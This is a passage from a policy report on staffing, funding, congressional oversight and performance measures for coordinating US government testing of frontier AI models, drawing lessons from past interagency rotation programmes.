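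A meeting in late 2008 went much better. Senior administrators from the agencies told each other who was in line for their top jobs and which of those people still needed joint duty. The agencies then traded these people, so one that gave up a promising leader got another in return. Hayden and colleagues wanted to hold the meeting regularly, but it happened only once.

GAO's *Intelligence Community Personnel* (2012) found that every agency except the Coast Guard was taking part in the rotation programme and that officials generally considered it useful. But the Director's office had set no goals for measuring the programme, and five people had run it in three years. Agencies disagreed about whether its main purpose was cooperation or personal development, so some sent intelligence analysts while others regularly sent administrative staff. The office could pay to fill fewer than 50 of the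 posts left empty by people on rotation. One agency was about to ban its employees from any rotation during which it would have to keep paying their salaries.

The current rules fix some of these problems. Under ODNI's *Intelligence Community Civilian Joint Duty Program Implementation Guidance* (2025), nobody can rise above grade 15, the top of the ordinary civil service scale, without joint duty credit. The host agency normally pays the salary, and the home agency must offer a returning employee a job at the same grade or higher. Each agency must also keep outgoing rotations at 3 percent or more of the eligible staff who still lack credit. However, an agency can count nominees whom no host selects, so in principle it could meet the target without sending anybody.

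It is hard to tell how well the programme works now. A U.S. Army web page mentions "thousands" of participants over ten years, which could be a large or small share of the workforce. Only 13 of the 18 agencies supplied data on joint duty for 2023, according to ODNI's *Annual Demographic Report Fiscal Year 2023* (2024).

### Three programmes that barely started

Attempts to spread the idea beyond intelligence have mostly failed. In May 2007 President Bush ordered a programme of education, training and rotations for "national security professionals", partly in response to Hurricane Katrina. The Congressional Research Service's *National Security Professionals and Interagency Reform* reports that officials expected the programme to cover about 20,000 employees. Its first education course had 38 students, 11 of them military officers, and did not run again the next year. When the students graduated,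 nobody had yet decided what training and experience they would need to complete the programme.

The central office had only a few staff and could monitor agencies but not compel them. Each agency chose which of its posts to include and got no extra money for them, so it had a reason to keep the list short. The military, the diplomatic service and the intelligence agencies negotiated special terms that kept them outside the programme's control. President Obama revived the programme in 2011 with a narrower focus on emergency management.

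Congress then tried a smaller version. A 2013 defence law called for at least 20 employees a year to rotate between national security agencies. By September 2015 nobody had done so, according to GAO's *National Security Personnel* (2015). The agencies were waiting for guidance from the government's personnel office, but the office thought they didn't need any. GAO recommended giving the programme a clear leader, but closed the recommendation in 2021 because it no longer expected anyone to act on it.

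The most recent attempt, and the closest to AI testing, is a programme Congress created in 2022 that lets federal cyber specialists work at another agency for six to twelve months. GAO's *Cyber Workforce* (2026) found that agencies had advertised at least 106 posts and received 634 applications, but only eight people had served. Many applicants had not obtained their own agency's permission, and others lacked the experience for the posts, which were mostly senior. Managers found it easier to rotate specialists within their own agency than to lend them to another.

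The personnel office reviewed the programme in 2024 and recommended giving home agencies a reason to take part, but it did not act on the recommendation. Agencies have advertised no posts since. The website that listed the posts closed, and the office decided it could not afford an account on the replacement.

| Programme | Planned size | Participation | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence joint duty, from 2006 | Most candidates for senior posts | "Thousands" in ten years | Agencies kept their best people |
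| National security professionals, 2007 | About 20,000 | 38 on the first course | Weak central office, no extra money |
| Interagency rotation, 2013 law | At least 20 a year | None by September 2015 | No clear leader |
| Cyber rotation, 2022 law | At least 106 posts | 8 | Home agencies gained nothing |

Some small exchanges have done better. GAO's *Interagency Collaboration* (2012) examined a State Department programme that lends diplomats to military commands and an Army programme that lends officers to civilian agencies. The number of diplomats had more than doubled in four years, to nearly 90, and the Army was sending 28 officers a year. Most participants and host supervisors who answered a survey thought the programmes improved cooperation, although fewer than half of the supervisors replied. The Army's programme was well designed because a civilian agency that received an officer could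 free one of its own staff to teach or study at the Army's college. One expert told GAO that a rotation has to be a "win-win", but the cyber programme took staff from their home agencies for a time and gave those agencies nothing in return.

### A rotation scheme for AI testers

A scheme for AI testers should therefore be small and exchange staff rather than lend them. CAISI has perhaps 25 staff, so lending three without replacements would remove more than a tenth of its workforce. If it sent an evaluator to the NSA and received a hacking specialist for the same twelve months, neither office would be short of staff. The heads of the testing teams at CAISI, the NSA and the energy laboratories could meet once a year to arrange exchanges, as the intelligence agencies did in 2008.

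Exchanges will not always match, so the scheme also needs spare posts. In 2005 the CSIS team proposed giving civilian agencies 10 percent more staff to cover for people away on courses or rotations. If the testing teams had 150 people in total, that would mean 15 extra posts, costing about $3.75 million a year at $250,000 each. That is a much smaller burden than leaving a team without a specialist just before a major release.

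Testers also need a personal reason to take a joint posting. They should have to complete one before leading a testing team or signing an assessment for the coordinator. Requiring one for every promotion would be excessive for such a small group, and could drive out brilliant engineers who don't want to manage anyone. The tester's home agency should give the host's appraisal full weight, and the tester should have a written right to return at the same grade or higher. Only completed postings should count towards an agency's target.

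The NSA and the laboratories should start security checks when they agree on an exchange, or a tester could spend much of the year waiting for a clearance. One manager should run the scheme for a fixed term of at least three years. The personnel office could oversee the scheme, since its director is a vice chair of the SI Force, but the office's record with the cyber programme is a good reason to put the scheme under the testing coordinator instead.

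### Pay and the move from AI companies

Rotation shares out the experts the government already has but doesn't add any. The America First Policy Institute puts the 2025 salary limit on the ordinary federal scale at $195,200 and median pay for software engineers in the AI industry above $500,000. Bonuses can raise a federal employee's total pay to $250,600, and the personnel office can allow more for critical posts. Recruits may also have to sell their shares in AI companies, which could cost them more than the cut in salary.

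The government cannot match the companies' pay, but it may not need to. In December 2025 it announced the Tech Force, which places technical staff in agencies for one or two years. More than 35,000 people expressed interest in the first month. That suggests many would accept lower pay for a short stint in government, though expressing interest takes far less commitment than accepting a job. Congress could extend special pay to a few dozen testers, and the coordinator could offer fixed two-year terms.

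The institute also proposes a part-time reserve, whose members could work for the government for up to 130 days a year without leaving their private jobs. This would suit an agency that wants help with its software, but it is a poor way to staff a testing team. An engineer who works for a developer cannot fairly judge its models, and other developers would object to showing theirs to a competitor's employee. Since there are so few frontier developers, these conflicts would keep reservists from AI companies out of most testing. They could still build testing tools or train government staff.

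The Partnership for Public Service's *Trading Places* found that staff exchanges between government and companies could improve skills and recruitment, but that avoiding conflicts of interest took effort. GAO reviewed agencies that borrow staff from outside organisations and found that they checked candidates for such conflicts. But the personnel office lacked complete and accurate data on how agencies used these arrangements, so it was hard to tell how many borrowed experts the government had or where they came from. The testing coordinator should publish a list of borrowed AI experts and where they came from.

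Testers will also leave for the companies whose models they have tested. A tester who hopes to work for a developer may test its models less strictly, but a long ban would put off good recruits. A reasonable compromise is to bar testers for one year from joining any developer whose model they assessed, and to pay them part of their salary during that year if they cannot find other suitable work.

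### Who controls the money

Suppose the coordinator needs an energy laboratory to spend $3 million on weapons tests next year, but the laboratory plans to spend $1 million. How much the laboratory ends up spending depends heavily on what Congress has allowed the coordinator to do.

If a coordinator can only advise, a laboratory can keep to its plan despite the coordinator's objections. The National Cyber Director is in roughly this position. The director reviews agencies' budget proposals and tells their heads whether the plans fit the national cyber strategy, but the heads don't have to change them.

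A coordinator who can certify budgets has more bargaining power. The laboratory's request would reach the White House budget office with a written finding that it was $2 million short, and the laboratory would have to defend the difference. Congress gave this power to the White House drug policy office. In 1997 its director, Barry McCaffrey, refused to certify the Pentagon's plans for fighting drugs and asked for $141 million more, and the Pentagon added part of it. Certification made the dispute visible, but McCaffrey still had to bargain. Certification is also slow, because agencies prepare their requests about a year before the money arrives.

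A coordinator who can move money could start the tests within weeks. The 2004 Act gave the Director of National Intelligence a similar power, but without the department head's consent, the Director could take less than $150 million, and less than 5 percent of a department's intelligence money, in a year. Even with such limits, an agency that loses money will complain to the committee that funds it, and the committee may forbid such transfers in the next spending law.

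It would be better to give the coordinator a separate fund to pay each agency for completed tests. Running three tests on each of twelve models a year, at $300,000 per test, would cost $10.8 million. That is slightly more than the lowest published estimate of CAISI's entire budget, which suggests that current funding falls far short of what the implied work would cost. The law should also require agencies to maintain their existing spending on tests, or they could cut it and let the fund make up the difference. Certification would still be useful for large items, such as classified computers, that a small fund could not buy.

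The same problem affects any task that a president assigns without new money, as Trump did in Executive Order 14409. Officials generally believe the law forbids them to lobby Congress for more. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they may instead propose a "zero cost solution" that does not solve the problem, pass the cost to outside organisations, or produce nothing. One group considered stating openly that the government would not rescue people stranded on commercial space missions, because it had no money for rescues and did not plan to request any. The group never released its document.

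For AI testing, the zero-cost option would probably be a short questionnaire that developers fill in themselves. Congress could make such a shortcut harder to hide by requiring the coordinator to list every assigned task, its cost and the source of the money, and to send Congress the list with the certifications. Officials would then be reporting costs because the law required it, rather than to lobby for a larger budget.

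### Committees with a claim on AI

Congress creates some of the divided loyalties it criticizes by spreading oversight across many committees. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission found that leaders of the Department of Homeland Security were appearing before 88 committees and subcommittees. It asked each chamber to create a single principal committee for homeland security. For intelligence, it recommended either one joint committee or a committee in each chamber with power over both legislation and funding.

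Congress did only part of this. Both chambers set up a main committee for homeland security, but in the Senate the Commerce Committee kept the Coast Guard and airport security, and the Judiciary Committee kept much of immigration. Later counts put the number of committees and subcommittees involved above 100. The hearings take up officials' time, but the greater harm is probably that the Secretary loses authority, because an agency head who loses an argument inside the department can look for a sympathetic chair in Congress.

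*Building Civilian Interagency Capacity for Missions Abroad*, a 2012 Congressional Research Service report, found no consensus among policymakers on whether Congress had to reform its own organisation along with the agencies. Several committees can notice problems that a single committee would miss, just as a second testing agency can. But they cannot easily judge a shared task if each sees only its own agency's part.

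AI testing already has this problem. In the Senate, the Commerce Committee oversees CAISI, the Armed Services and Intelligence committees oversee the NSA, the Energy Committee has a say over the Department of Energy's laboratories, and the Homeland Security Committee oversees CISA. Four spending subcommittees fund these bodies. Any one of them could cut its agency's tests and leave a gap in the overall assessment without discussing AI.

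By late 2026, Senator Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, had called for a bipartisan select committee to coordinate AI policy (Keith, 2026). After Democrats won the Senate that November, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen competed to lead the new majority. On 19 November, their colleague John Hickenlooper wrote to both, asking for their plans on AI. He suggested a select committee that would have enough power and resources to keep up with the technology and would "complement the work of our other relevant committees" (Hickenlooper, 2026).

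Van Hollen answered within days by proposing a bipartisan committee of both chambers, according to Giella's *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader* (2026). He also wanted existing committees to oversee the industry more actively. The Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) described a wider debate among Senate Democrats over how to set limits on AI quickly. The new Congress could take up either plan when it meets in January 2027.

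Both plans would add a committee, and neither senator proposed taking authority from existing committees. That makes the plans easier to pass but less likely to solve the problem. Most joint committees can hold hearings and publish reports but cannot send bills to the floor. Hickenlooper also hoped that a select committee would position Democrats as the party Americans trust on AI, which may discourage Republicans from joining it.

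The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was the main exception among joint committees. From 1946 to 1977 it could write bills and had almost complete control of its subject. It was one of the most powerful committees in the history of Congress, and critics thought it had become too favorable to the industry it oversaw. Giving one committee this much control can make oversight coherent, but it can also exclude outsiders who would have objected.

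The Senate Intelligence Committee offers a better model. Since 1976 it has been able to write legislation, and it reserves seats for members of the Appropriations, Armed Services, Foreign Relations and Judiciary committees. An AI committee could reserve seats for the committees that oversee the testing agencies. It would write the law on testing and halts and hold one annual hearing on the whole system. The older committees would keep control of their agencies' other work. Their chairs would give up some authority, but much less than the 9/11 Commission asked of them.

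### A scorecard fixed in advance

GAO recommends eight practices to agencies that share a task: agree on common outcomes, hold people accountable, bridge differences in culture, keep leadership in place, clarify roles, include everyone relevant, pool resources and information, and keep written agreements up to date. Almost any official could claim to do all of this, so Congress should set numerical measures for the practices before the reform starts, when nobody can yet pick the ones that will make their results look good.

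The scorecard below assumes that Congress makes CAISI's director the coordinator and reviews the results after one year and again after two. All the figures are invented.

| Measure | Practice it tests | Baseline | Two-year target | After one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median time from incident report to first decision | Common outcomes | 60 hours | 12 hours | 18 hours |
| New frontier models fully tested before release | Common outcomes | 6 of 15 | 80 percent | 12 of 16 |
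| Disputes unresolved after 14 days | Accountability | 9 | 2 | 3 |
| Handovers completed on time in unannounced exercises | Clear roles | 3 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Staff exchanges completed | Bridging cultures | 0 | 15 | 6 |
| Assigned tasks with enough money | Pooled resources | 4 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 7 of 12 |

The baseline should cover the year before the reform and come from existing records where possible, because waiting a year to collect new data would delay the reform. The law must also define its terms. If a model tested for only an afternoon could count as "fully tested", the second measure would improve immediately without any better testing. A model should count as fully tested only if all three teams finished their tests and the developer received the results before the model went on sale.

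The auditor could run an unannounced drill at 2 a.m. on a Saturday, sending the reporting desk a realistic report of an attack and timing each handover. Officials should learn within minutes that it is a drill, so that nobody suspends a real customer's account. In the example, four handovers were late. If all four happened at weekends, the agencies would need more weekend staff, and redrawing their responsibilities would not help.

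Speed alone can be misleading. Lutnick's quick order on Fable 5 would have looked excellent on this scorecard despite the doubtful evidence behind it, so the auditor should also record how many halts a repeat test supported. One disastrous delay may not show up in a median, so the scorecard should list the slowest case too.

The small numbers will limit what anyone can conclude. Even if nothing had changed, a rise at least as large as from 6 of 15 models tested to 12 of 16 would happen by chance roughly 5 percent of the time. Other things will also change at the same time, which is what made Goldwater-Nichols hard to judge. Congress could reduce this problem by putting the coordinator in charge of the hacking and weapons tests first and the escape tests six months later. If all three improved equally during those six months, the coordinator would probably not be the reason.

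The coordinator should not be the one to judge how well the division is working. GAO is the natural auditor because it works for Congress and has experience with rotation schemes, but it can only recommend changes. GAO (2024) reported that the office of the Director of National Intelligence had carried out 63 of the 108 recommendations it had received since 2011, or 58 percent. Access can also be a problem. GAO began auditing intelligence joint duty in January 2010 but had to suspend the work, partly because the rules on what its auditors could see were not ready. It did not resume until August 2011. The law should give a few auditors with security clearances access to the NSA's test results from the first day.

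Finally, the arrangement should expire after three years unless Congress renews it. That would leave a year after the second review to draft something better. But an expiry date does not guarantee that anyone will fix a failing programme. The law behind the cyber rotation programme expires in June 2027, but the programme stopped about two years earlier and nobody revived it.

Expiry dates can also do damage if Congress is merely late to renew a law. A law that protected companies when they shared information about cyberattacks lapsed for about six weeks from 30 September 2025, during a budget dispute. Therefore, only the division of work between agencies should expire, while developers' duty to report incidents and the power to halt a dangerous model should stay in force.

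Congress should also decide in advance what happens after a bad score. For example, if the coordinator has missed three or more of the six targets after two years, the President could have 90 days to name a different coordinator or explain to Congress in writing why the present one should stay. If the missed targets were mostly about money and staff, Congress would have to review its own spending decisions before blaming the coordinator.
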